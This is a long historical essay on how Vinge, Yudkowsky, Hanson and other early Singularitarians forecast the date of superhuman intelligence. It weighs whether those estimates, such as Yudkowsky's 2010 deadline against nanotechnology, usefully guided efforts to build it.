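# Does forecasting the date of a technological Singularity help those trying to bring it about?

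## The Singularity, its would-be builders and the dates they gave

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation of intelligence greater than human, and the break in history that its proponents expect to follow. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its usual form. His first piece on it appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and a full essay followed ten years later. Around 2000, a small group who shared the idea set out to bring the event about. They talked mostly by email and argued a good deal about when it would come.

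### Vinge's essay

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely joined to their machines that they count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain directly. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, technical progress would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

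Vinge expected a break because of speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, a mind that ran those simulations faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. It could also design its own successors. Vinge credited this last idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had called the process an "intelligence explosion" and thought the machine to start it would more likely than not exist by the end of the century.

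Vinge based his own dates on hardware. Three of his four routes depend largely on better computers, and computers had improved at a steady rate for decades, so he predicted the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been predicting it within thirty years for three decades. To avoid this criticism, Vinge gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

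Vinge's evidence for that range was weaker than the range suggests. He described an August 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers fell three orders of magnitude short of the human brain, and others thought the gap might be as much as ten. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. But Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after the hardware had gone well past the human level, which is hard to reconcile with 2030 as an outer limit. He conceded that the Singularity might never come if the pessimists about the brain were right.

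### The argument of September 1998

Much of the early discussion of Vinge's idea took place on the Extropians email list, which grew up around the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The discussion tended to wander, and in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to focus it. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, thirteen did, Vinge responded, and anyone could join in on the list from 6 to 20 September.

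Hanson wanted to know what Vinge was claiming about timing. He took the claim to be that progress speeds up as the processors behind it speed up, and he saw two problems with that. Progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the past century, computers had become enormously faster with little effect on the overall rate of progress. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, replied that the world might still have too little computing power for the effect to show. He suggested comparing humanity's total brainpower with the total power of its computers. If the computers' share kept growing with the economy and with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, it would make up most of the total within a few decades, and problem-solving capacity might then grow thousands or millions of times over. Hanson answered that this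 implied a doubling perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

Finney's crossing point is also a different event from the one in Vinge's essay. Machines could surpass humanity in total without any single machine being smarter than a person, and one superhuman machine could exist long before the totals crossed.

Another gap opened up between human-level and superhuman machines. Hanson quoted a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen and already the list's most insistent advocate of the Singularity, in which computers reach human equivalence around 2035 and take over the work of designing faster computers. Suppose they need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling again takes them two years as they experience it, but only one by the calendar, and the one after that takes six months. The calendar times add up to a finite sum,

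2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so computing speed runs off to infinity around 2039. Hanson doubted the premise that more thinking applied to chips shortens the doubling time in proportion. Humanity had tripled in number since 1930 and the pace of hardware had not followed. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate feedback, and that as an actual scenario it was not plausible.

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, allowed for a much longer gap in his comment for Hanson. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually, but he thought enormous improvements beyond it might take years, decades or even centuries. Two people who agree on the year of human-level AI could therefore give dates for the Singularity that differ by a century.

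Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose dates later became the best known, also distinguished human-level AI from the Singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he reasons from the exponential growth of computing power. In 2005 he put human-level AI at around 2029 and the Singularity at 2045, according to an encyclopedia text that *Singularity 2017*, a newsgroup post, reproduces. His Singularity is a threshold in the total computing power of machines, rather than the arrival of Vinge's first superhuman mind.

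Vinge's replies to the list made his own date even less definite. He reduced his concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for some more years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than any before. Asked to bet, he ranked a very rapid takeoff as most likely, followed by no Singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their software. His range of 2005 to 2030 did not reflect this second possibility, though he evidently gave it considerable weight. Hanson gave up at this point, concluding that Vinge's views on how soon the event would come were no part of the concept and that Vinge was not willing to defend them.

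### From discussion to building

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the Extropians list. In Yudkowsky (1999), *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced a new, restricted list, he reported three standing complaints about the old one: its members did not talk enough about what to do now, they lacked the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. The new list would bring enthusiasts together with AI researchers, science-fiction authors and internet tycoons, and Yudkowsky said he would relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. He ruled out futuristic debate and asked members to take elsewhere any question that did not reflect an immediate choice on the way to a reachable goal.

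A second list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had drawn up. The Foresight Institute, in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, explains that a person's level depends on which future technologies they can face with "calm acceptance"; level four includes the Singularity. An invitation to the list's first online chat, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, warned newcomers that moderators kept to advanced topics and preferred not to go over the basics again.

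Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the organisation a few months later, on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It intended to do this by building a seed AI, a program that starts below the human level and can improve its own design. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had already proposed 2010 as the year to finish.

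By then the would-be builders called themselves Singularitarians. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* defines a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", which excludes people who merely expect it. Worley says Singularitarians work only on the technologies that lead to the Singularity, because they reason that everything else will either become pointless afterwards or go much faster.

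Worley says that Singularitarians are most often asked "when", and that their answers all fall between "now" and about 2030. Those who said "now" believed that the hardware already existed and only the software was missing. The earliest dates given for a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump to superhuman intelligence, were 2005 to 2010. Worley thought that if everything else failed, it should be possible by 2040 to find a working program by brute force, trying one piece of code after another.

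These answers are hard to test. According to Worley, most Singularitarians agreed that if 2030 passed without a Singularity, some existential disaster had probably prevented it. The absence of a Singularity by then would count as evidence of catastrophe, when the likelier explanation might be that the estimate was wrong.

### Target dates and forecasts

A forecast is an estimate of when an event is likely to happen, best given as a spread of probabilities over years. A target date is when a group intends to finish, whether or not that is the most likely date. Events can prove a forecast wrong, whereas a group that misses its target has failed but may not have believed anything false. The people on the lists gave only a year in both cases, and readers confused the two.

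Yudkowsky himself usually kept targets and predictions apart. In his 1998 comment for Hanson he mentioned that his T-shirts carried the words "Singularity 2005", and added that this was a target date, not a prediction. His actual guess at the time was the same as Vinge's, 2005 to 2030. When a list member asked a year later where his figure of 2020 came from, Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *Re: Singularity?* that it was a "CRNS" date, for "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning the year in which a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody intervened. Here that was when AI researchers would get there if he were "not running things". He wanted to have it done by 2005, which implies that he thought he could bring it forward by fifteen years.

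In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) laid out a "hoped-for" timeline for the Singularity. The entry for 1999 to 2007 is "Nothing much happens". In July 2007 the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist when he wrote, asks for a day's use of the world's spare computers. The seed AI starts up on 8 January 2008 and is rewriting itself by 9 a.m. Eastern time. The Singularity occurs at 2 p.m. that day. After the Institute had settled on its own date, Yudkowsky said that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He wanted 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of it with $100 million a year. The Institute hoped to finish in 2008 or so.

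He also forecast a date, and in January 2001 he mentioned that it had moved from 2025 to 2008. Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, recalled an even earlier forecast of 2035. Fehlinger liked the idea, but he expected a desktop computer in 2008 to have a ten-gigahertz processor and some gigabytes of memory. He thought this too crude to compare with living brains unless somebody found a wholly new kind of hardware.

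Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, gave as his main reason that he now believed he knew how to build a seed AI himself, on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude, because neurons fire only about two hundred times a second and the brain needs vast numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast processor does in sequence. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that cut alone would bring the date forward by fifteen to twenty years, enough to account for the whole shift from 2025 to 2008. nde_plume (2001), a pseudonymous member writing in the same thread, went further and argued from Moravec's figures that anyone who bought enough computers could already match the brain.

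In October 2001 Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, observed that members divided themselves mainly by the year they projected. He held to 2006, and thought that "mainstream" projections ran from 2020 to 2050, with newer ones closer to 2015 or 2020. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Yudkowsky (2001) objected to the single year Clemmensen had assigned him and instead gave a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010. He assumed that there would be no great upheaval, such as a nuclear war, and that the Singularity Institute, his own project, would exist.

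Others repeated such careful statements inaccurately. In *When Singularity?*, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) mistook Clemmensen's prediction of 2006 for Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky (2002) gave him the current range, 2005 to 2020, in *Re: When Singularity?*. Yudkowsky has described how he chose this range without calculating it. He began with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends outward until anything beyond them seemed not very likely.

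| Who, and when | Date given | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Forecast of greater-than-human intelligence, by any route |
| Yudkowsky, September 1999 | 2020; 2005 | Forecast for AI without his involvement; target |
| Yudkowsky, October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Hoped-for schedule |
| Yudkowsky, January 2001 | 2008, range up to 2020 | Forecast |
| Clemmensen, October 2001 | 2006 | Forecast |
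| "Mainstream", as Clemmensen reported it, October 2001 | 2020 to 2050; newer ones 2015 to 2020 | Forecasts by others |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | Peak 2008 to 2010, below 5% at 2005 and 2020 | Forecast, assuming a Singularity Institute |
| Yudkowsky, January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029; 2045 | Forecasts of human-level AI and of a computing threshold |

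Samantha Atkins, replying on the list to the 2008 date, asked to see the development plan, the funding and the staff. Chris Hibbert (2001) thought this unfair. He wrote in the same thread that Yudkowsky had revised a personal projection and explained why, and that demanding schedules and budgets went beyond anything Yudkowsky had offered. In a further reply to Atkins, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a sequence of steps without dates: the Institute would get its tax exemption, he would work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it, the Institute would find money and engineers, and work would begin.

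People trying to build the Singularity disagreed about whether forecasting its date was useful to them. Some held that they could use an estimate to decide which project to start, how much money to raise and what to leave for later. Others held that the Singularity would come when somebody built it, and that guessing the year did nothing to help build it.

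## The case that date estimates should direct the work

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published a plan for bringing about the Singularity, built around estimated dates. He announced it in an email (Yudkowsky, 2000, *SITE*) that said, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." In *The Plan to Singularity*, he explained that he considered 2010 the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies came into use, rather than the most likely year. He would have preferred 2005, but wrote that builders could not count on finishing by then, or on having until 2020.

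He called this kind of planning "navigation". A navigator compares several possible futures and asks how much each available action would change their probabilities, whereas a futurist, as he saw it, picks a single future and predicts it. Navigation still requires forecasting, because nobody can tell what an action would change without some idea of what would happen otherwise.

### Current Rate No Singularity

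That idea came from CRNS time. Yudkowsky had already used CRNS time in 1999, when he estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 without intervention. In the plan, he gave a CRNS date to every technology he thought might produce or prevent the Singularity.

Each date assumes that none of the other technologies has arrived yet. The 2040 date for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, assumes that its developers have no advanced nanotechnology. The 2020 date for AI assumes that nobody has built computers out of molecular parts. An early success in one field would speed up the others, so nobody should expect all the dates to hold. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how far each field was in 2000 from its goal. He called this the current distance, as opposed to the "dependent distance".

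| Technology | CRNS date | Years behind nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | 0 |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands that join a brain to a computer | 2020 | 10 |
| Contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | 50 |

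By nanotechnology he meant machines that build things atom by atom, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in the 1980s. He started from a 1995 article in *Wired* that quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015, compared this with other experts' guesses, and adjusted for progress since. He estimated a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance that it would arrive by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010, or possibly earlier, because of reported breakthroughs and announcements of large investments. Nanotechnology is the only entry for which he gave a range of probabilities; the other dates are single years that he described as his best guesses.

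### Why AI had to come before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky put nanotechnology first on the list because he expected a war. Machines that can build anything atom by atom can build weapons, and he thought powerful organisations would develop the military uses as fast as possible, try to keep them from everyone else, and then use them for blackmail or attack. Nanotechnological weapons lacked several built-in limitations of nuclear weapons that helped to explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. He expected most of the Earth's population to become casualties and saw a significant chance of human extinction.

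He admitted how vague this was. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what it could do at each, and he found it hard to imagine how governments would react. Even so, he projected that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world.

Yudkowsky thought that only a mind much smarter than a human could prevent the catastrophe, and only if it had enough power and existed before the weapons did. In the table, AI arrives ten years after nanotechnology and uploading thirty years after, if nobody speeds them up. He considered AI easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a determined effort might make up the ten years. Uploading had thirty years to make up, and he thought its technologies were considerably harder to speed up, so he judged that race "basically impossible" to win. He concluded that those who wanted a Singularity should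 build AI, and finish between 2005 and 2010.

The dates support Yudkowsky's choice of AI less than they seem to. They rule out uploading, but the headbands have the same CRNS date as AI, and re-engineered adults come five years sooner than either. His preference for AI over these two depended on his judgement about which fields respond best to money and effort, and he gave no figures for that.

His spread for nanotechnology also gives a rough estimate of how much meeting the target would have helped. If the chances outside his two intervals are split equally between early and late, and the whole curve is moved two years earlier to match the revised midpoint, nanotechnology has a chance of about 18% of arriving by 2005, 50% by 2010 and over 97% by 2018. An AI finished in 2005 would probably have arrived before nanotechnology, while one finished in 2020 would have had almost no chance of doing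 so. One finished in 2010, the official target date, would have had only an even chance, which is a good reason for preferring 2005.

Yudkowsky also used the deadline to argue against infighting. Some transhumanists preferred uploading because they expected a superhuman mind that began as a person to be kinder than one that began as a program. He wrote that even if they were right, it would not make sense for them to sabotage AI research, because a fight between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and so make the war more likely.

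### Consequences for method and money

The deadline shaped most of the practical choices in the plan. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single team with a realistic budget to write in time. He thought AI would have to grow as fast as the Web had, which would take an industry. He proposed to start one with two open-source projects, whose code anybody could read, use and improve. Aicore was to be a general framework for AI programs, and Flare a new programming language. He expected businesses to adopt them because they made software cheaper to write, and thousands of outside programmers to improve them. The final seed AI project would draw on the result. The AI did not strictly need Flare in the early stages, but he wanted to put the first resources into it because it was the easier project and would attract programmers sooner.

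He rejected venture capital for the same reason. Starting a company and taking it public would take too many years, and he joked that by then "the planet will probably have fried". An investor would also insist on keeping the code private, leaving the project with ten full-time developers when it might have had one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers.

Patents posed a similar difficulty. An American patent lasts twenty years, so a patent on an algorithm that every mind needs would outlast the deadline. Even a five-year patent would have been too long. Yudkowsky therefore outlined a licence under which anyone who built on Aicore would have to let open-source projects use the resulting inventions, whether patented or not. He also declined to rely on new kinds of computer chip, which would have helped a great deal but take manufacturers a long time to develop.

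He worked back from 2010 to set his schedule. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year of handing it to another programmer, to have Aicore doing something impressive after two or three years, and to have a substantial number of users after four. That left six years for everything else. He admitted that this schedule made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He refused to make detailed schedules for anything beyond the first versions because he thought a date was worth working out only if somebody had to act on it soon. For later work, he wrote, "I don't see what current decisions would be affected".

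The effect on the budget is easier to see than the effect on the schedule. Yudkowsky estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. That would pay for one developer on Flare and for himself on Aicore. With around $10 million, the Institute could employ whole teams and go as far as it needed to, "given indefinite time". He thought it might beat the deadline only with $100 million to $1 billion or more. By his estimates, then, a chance of beating the deadline would cost ten to a hundred times as much as working without one. A group that shared his plan but expected nanotechnology in 2060 could have aimed for about $10 million.

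But he put no dates on the Institute's growth. He expected it to move to each new stage whenever it got the money, which in his reading of history was "usually random chance". He used the deadline to decide how much to ask for, but with only $100,000 he would have hired the same two programmers whatever the deadline.

A planner who relies on a race also has to consider losing it. Yudkowsky said he would be overjoyed to have until 2020 but suspected that the real deadline might be closer to 2005, and he prepared several fallbacks in case nanotechnology came first:

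- Engineers could design survival stations in space beforehand, so that some part of humanity could leave soon after the first nanotechnology appeared.
- Programmers could write a "brute force" seed AI for computers that did not exist yet. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, and nanotechnology would supply the computing power. Yudkowsky thought this the most effective of the fallbacks, because it would reduce the dangerous interval to little more than the time it took to build the first nanocomputers.
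- Doctors might use nanotechnology to boost somebody's brain in an emergency. He had less faith in this, since devices that can work safely inside a body would probably arrive later than weapons that work in the open air.
- The builders could make themselves known to nanotechnology laboratories such as Zyvex, so as to have access when the breakthrough came.
- Somebody could store a record of AI research where it would survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia. He guessed that such a war would set humanity back by ten to fifty years and then leave it facing the same race.

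These depend on which technology comes first, not on a particular year, and a builder could have justified the cheaper ones without believing the 2010 estimate.

### The rule for choosing between actions

Yudkowsky also set out the general rule behind navigation. For each action, list the possible futures, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up the results. Then take the action with the highest total. In his example, action 1 leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. Action 2 leads to war with a probability of 20% and to the Singularity with a probability of 45%. He did not assign values, but the example is easy to complete. Let the Singularity be worth 1, the war −*v*, and everything else 0:

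Action 1: 0.50 − 0.30*v*

Action 2: 0.45 − 0.20*v*

Action 2 is better when 0.10*v* > 0.05, or *v* > 0.5. A planner should therefore accept a five-percentage-point drop in the probability of a Singularity in exchange for a ten-point drop in the probability of war if the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good.

Yudkowsky's other beliefs provide a way to measure how bad a war is in these units. He thought that a Singularity would come sooner or later as long as intelligent life survived in the solar system, and that a war which killed everyone would rule it out for good. Suppose that if neither event happens in the period under consideration, a Singularity follows later with probability *q*, and that a late Singularity is worth as much as an early one. Action 1 then gives a total chance of 0.50 + 0.20*q*, and action 2 gives 0.45 + 0.35*q*. Action 2 is better whenever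 *q* is above one third. Yudkowsky would have put *q* close to 1, so by his beliefs action 2 was clearly better. His first rule of navigation, "do not lose permanently", leads to the same choice.

He said he had never done the arithmetic. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten, and that if small changes in the assumptions changed the advice, a planner should decide in some other way. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that the probabilities are guesses, because with stakes this lopsided, the advice will stay the same even if the guesses are quite bad.

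But the rule only works if the planner knows which action reduces the chance of war, and that depends on the dates. If nanotechnology is due in 2010 and AI in 2020, speeding up AI might reduce that chance a great deal. If nanotechnology is due in 2060, AI will arrive forty years earlier anyway, and speeding it up would gain little. An error of several decades would have affected Yudkowsky's conclusion, though an error of a few years would not.

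### Planning for the early or the late end

A year after he published the plan, Yudkowsky explained to Fehlinger why his own forecast had moved up to 2008. He cited his new ideas about seed AI and computing power, as well as faster progress than he had expected in nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, in cognitive science and commercial AI. He had also stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine that he would ever collect a cent of Social Security, the American state pension, and now asked when he would need to do a thing "if I want to do it before the Singularity".

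These questions call for different parts of the same forecast. Somebody deciding whether to save for old age needs the late end of the range, because the Singularity might not come before the money runs out. Somebody with work to finish before the Singularity needs the early end. When Fehlinger remarked that a Singularity in 2008 would come before he had paid off his mortgage, Yudkowsky told him not to rely on it, since the range still ran to 2020. With a range rather than a single date, the same man could plan his research for 2008 and his mortgage for 2020 without contradicting himself.

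However, the new question is a poor reason for changing a forecast. Faster progress in nanotechnology is evidence about timing, but a decision to prepare for the early end of the range is not. If that decision helped to move the published date from 2025 to 2008, part of the change reflected what Yudkowsky was using the date for, and a reader who took 2008 as Yudkowsky's best estimate of the likeliest year would have been partly misled.

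In October 2001 Yudkowsky used a forecast to rule out planning for later dates. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, had joked that people who put the Singularity in 2040 or 2050 could avoid looking foolish by being in an old people's home, or frozen, when the time came. Yudkowsky took the point seriously and thought that fear of embarrassment led people to plan for 2040, when he put nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020. Without an organised drive for the Singularity, he would extend the range to 2025, but no further. "If it happens in 2050, it doesn't happen," he wrote. He considered a Singularity that late absurd and not worth planning for, short of a nuclear war or a general revolt against technology.

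This goes well beyond the previous year's plan, in which Yudkowsky advised builders to prepare for any future with a reasonable chance of occurring. A chance of a few per cent can deserve much preparation when the stakes are high and the work takes little effort. He could dismiss 2050 only by being almost certain about it. He invited people to hold him to the claim, and both of his date ranges have since passed without a Singularity or either of his exceptions. Anyone who took his advice would have refused to start a project that needed thirty years.

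### The deadline that never came

The plan did not guide the work for long. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan had become obsolete. He wrote that the Institute might not need an AI industry and did not currently intend to use open-source methods. The long sequence of technologies had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. His main reason for the changes was that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder.

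Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology had not eased, but his estimate of how long his own side would take had changed. In January 2000 a private team looked too slow to beat the deadline, so he wanted an open industry. A few months later a private team looked fast enough, so he dropped the industry, although the deadline was the same. A builder in a race needs to estimate both his rival's date and his own, and Yudkowsky's method proved very sensitive to his estimate of his own.

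The date for nanotechnology, the rival, was also poorly supported. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the plan that he had left out the sources for most of his CRNS numbers, and the one source he did name for nanotechnology is weak evidence. Drexler had also given 2015 in *Wired*, two years before the article that Yudkowsky cited. The text, kept in Elon University's record of old predictions, says that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size at around that time, and that a million supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket. This forecast extends a trend in computer parts and gives no date for machines that can build weapons or copies of themselves. When Al Gore, then a senator, asked Drexler what might be possible by 2010, Drexler replied that he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not how fast a research programme would progress.

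Scientists disagreed about whether such machines could work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, who disputed that devices could position individual atoms and molecules to make them react. Date estimates whose probabilities add up to nearly 100% by 2020 leave almost no room for the possibility that Smalley was right.

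The investment Yudkowsky had counted on arrived, but most of it went to other work. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), the planners of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Bill Clinton proposed in 2000, at first wanted to build large structures atom by atom. Once it had money to distribute, the initiative redefined nanotechnology as the control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, so makers of fine powders and coatings qualified for funds. By 2022 nobody had built Drexler's machines. J. Storrs Hall, one of their chief advocates, thought that with enough urgency they might transform living standards in a decade or two, about as far off as Yudkowsky had placed them in 2000.

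Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology only a small chance of arriving after 2020, so its absence counts heavily against his estimate. Had he thought early arrival merely possible, he could still have been right to prepare for it, just as people are right to insure houses that never burn down. His error could have done harm, because he used the deadline to justify taking risks with AI. He wrote that builders could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get", but with another thirty years they could have been very picky.

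### Later versions of the argument

By 2009 and 2010 the Institute's researchers and their readers were having the same discussion, but their preferences had reversed and AI had replaced nanotechnology as the danger. According to a participant in a workshop held after one of the Institute's annual conferences, almost everyone there, including Yudkowsky and everyone else from the Institute, hoped that uploading would come before AI. The only people who hoped AI would come first were those building it and not working on its safety.

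The participants in this discussion still thought the order of arrival should guide the work, but they did not settle on one order. One of them argued that AI and uploading each needed its own probability distribution over arrival dates, and that AI's date was uncertain enough to give it a substantial chance of coming either first or second. If AI came first, there would be less time to make it safe, so research on its risks would be very valuable. If uploading came first, it might be more useful to work out how societies of uploaded minds could cooperate to regulate dangerous AI.

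Another commenter used hardware estimates to work out whether AI or human uploads would come first. If researchers could run a one-gram mammal brain at a thousandth of its natural speed, they would need roughly a million times as much computing power to run a human brain at full speed. A million is about twenty doublings, so the commenter expected this to take two decades if nobody found a more efficient method, long enough for discoveries about the brain to help AI researchers finish first. If somebody did find one, military funding might lead to human uploads within years. The two-decade estimate assumes that computing power doubles every year. If it doubles every eighteen months, as people on the lists had often assumed, the same step takes thirty years.

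When somebody asked whether they should try to change the dates by steering researchers from AI towards neuroscience, the reply was that it is hard to change how fast a field develops. It was easier to analyse both routes and publish the results, so that people would know where to concentrate. Clemmensen had long thought it similarly hard to hurry the Singularity along. Here people wanted date estimates in order to choose what to study, whereas Yudkowsky in 2000 had wanted them in order to find out how much he had to speed up AI.

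Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, gave the argument its most general form in a 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion. The central line in *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon intelligence explosion*, an online discussion of the text before publication, is that uncertainty is not a "get out of prediction free" card. People still have to decide whether to save for retirement and whether to support work on the risks of AI. How well those choices turn out depends partly on whether AI arrives soon, so a person who refuses to estimate the date makes them without having thought about when AI might arrive.

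One reader proposed a stronger version, in which the choice itself amounts to a prediction, so that people who decline to fund AI safety research suggest that they do not think AI is near. This inference is too strong, because they may think that AI is near but that the research is useless, or that somebody else will pay for it. A person who does fund it may give AI in the next decade only a 5% chance and consider that enough. The same reader's alternative wording is more defensible. Uncertainty about climate change does not make every policy equally good, and better information can still lead to better decisions.

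Muehlhauser and Salamon cited research showing that nearly everyone is overconfident, experts included, and warned readers that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive is probably wrong. They also used an example to show the weakness of any forecast that assumes a constant pace, as CRNS time does. A man who digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch in a day might expect the whole job to take 100 days. If twenty more diggers then join him and each work at his pace, they will finish the rest in under five.

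They hoped for more from uploading, which they thought might be largely a matter of improving existing microscopes and computers and therefore easier to predict than other kinds of AI. A commenter on the draft pointed out that this applies only to the latest date in the range. Steady improvement of known tools indicates when a technology should arrive at the latest, but it is a much weaker guide to how early the technology might come, since a new invention could bring it forward at any time. This is a problem for planning by deadlines, because a builder who must finish before something else happens needs to know the earliest date that thing could happen.

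Yudkowsky still thought there was a deadline after he disavowed his early dates. In Horgan's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky imagined a secret island project where well-paid researchers could work on parts of the problem without publishing anything that brought disaster closer. He said they would still be working "to an unknown deadline". Such researchers have good reason to hurry and to do the most important work first. But they cannot calculate how much time they have to make up, as Yudkowsky did in 2000 when he subtracted 2010 from 2020 and got ten years.

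## The case that guessing the date contributes nothing

The people who argued against date estimates belonged to the same small circle as the people who made them, and some did both. Yudkowsky built his 2000 plan around dates and also wrote much of the case against caring about them. One objection was that nobody can know the date, so builders waste their time estimating it. Another was that prediction can take the place of action, in which case even an accurate date could do harm. Other objectors doubted that a small group could change the date, or thought that builders had better things to do.

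### Nobody can know

In October 2000 a member of the Extropians list complained that twenty years of technological predictions had been too optimistic. Andrew Lias (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, agreed that such predictions almost always fail, but thought it just as dangerous to assume that every one is too optimistic. Science-fiction writers of the golden age had expected colonies on the Moon by 2000, he wrote, but none of them had imagined a computer that wasn't gigantic. He thought the Singularity might happen by 2020, in 2520, or the next day if some obscure line of research "hits the jackpot". Nobody knew what would speed it up or slow it down, so he thought it foolish to assert that it would happen before any given time. He added that AI researchers had embarrassed themselves with overconfident dates so often that many outsiders considered the whole field a joke.

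Leitl replied the same day that this was too harsh. He argued that people could surely assign probabilities, as long as they assumed that no great war, climate upheaval or asteroid interrupted civilisation. He thought the event extremely unlikely to happen the next day, but expected the probability to then rise quickly, peak around 2020 or slightly later, and fall away long before 2520. He said he would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050.

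Lias's three dates are compatible with Leitl's curve, since a person can think all three possible and one of them much likelier than the others. But Leitl did not say where his curve came from, and ignorance alone does not supply one. Suppose somebody in 2000 knows only that the Singularity will come within the next 520 years. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it comes by 2020 is

20 ÷ 520 ≈ 4%.

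If every doubling of the wait is equally likely instead, starting from a wait of one year, the chance is

ln 20 ÷ ln 520 ≈ 48%.

Both are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but a builder would plan very differently around each. Leitl needed evidence to prefer one to the other.

Leitl had a better reply to Lias's practical worry, which was that a Singularity might leave him behind or kill him. Lias thought that people could control only the conditions in which it started, and hoped that they would see "*just* far enough ahead" to avoid blundering into it. Leitl answered that "we have to decide today, in face of limited data", using whatever faulty models were available, because changing course would become harder the longer people waited. Anyone who wants to prepare the starting conditions has to assume something about how long there is to do it, even without naming a year.

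The concept of the Singularity itself seems to give a reason to distrust forecasts, since its proponents held that nobody could foresee what superhuman minds would do. In July 1998 Hanson asked whether his forecasts about 2098 were no better than an ancestor's would have been in 1898. Leitl said they were essentially no better if a Singularity came in between, because only the laws of physics would then rule anything out. Hanson answered that someone who learns of more possibilities spreads probability more widely, and that this alone improves the forecast, because whatever happens is more likely to have been given some probability beforehand. Clemmensen called this "True, but not very helpful".

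Leitl dated the Singularity two years later without contradicting himself, because the date depends on what human engineers do first, while what happens afterwards depends on minds that nobody understands. Hanson's argument also applies to dates. Leitl's curve, which put some probability after 2050, has held up better since then than Yudkowsky's, which put almost none after 2020.

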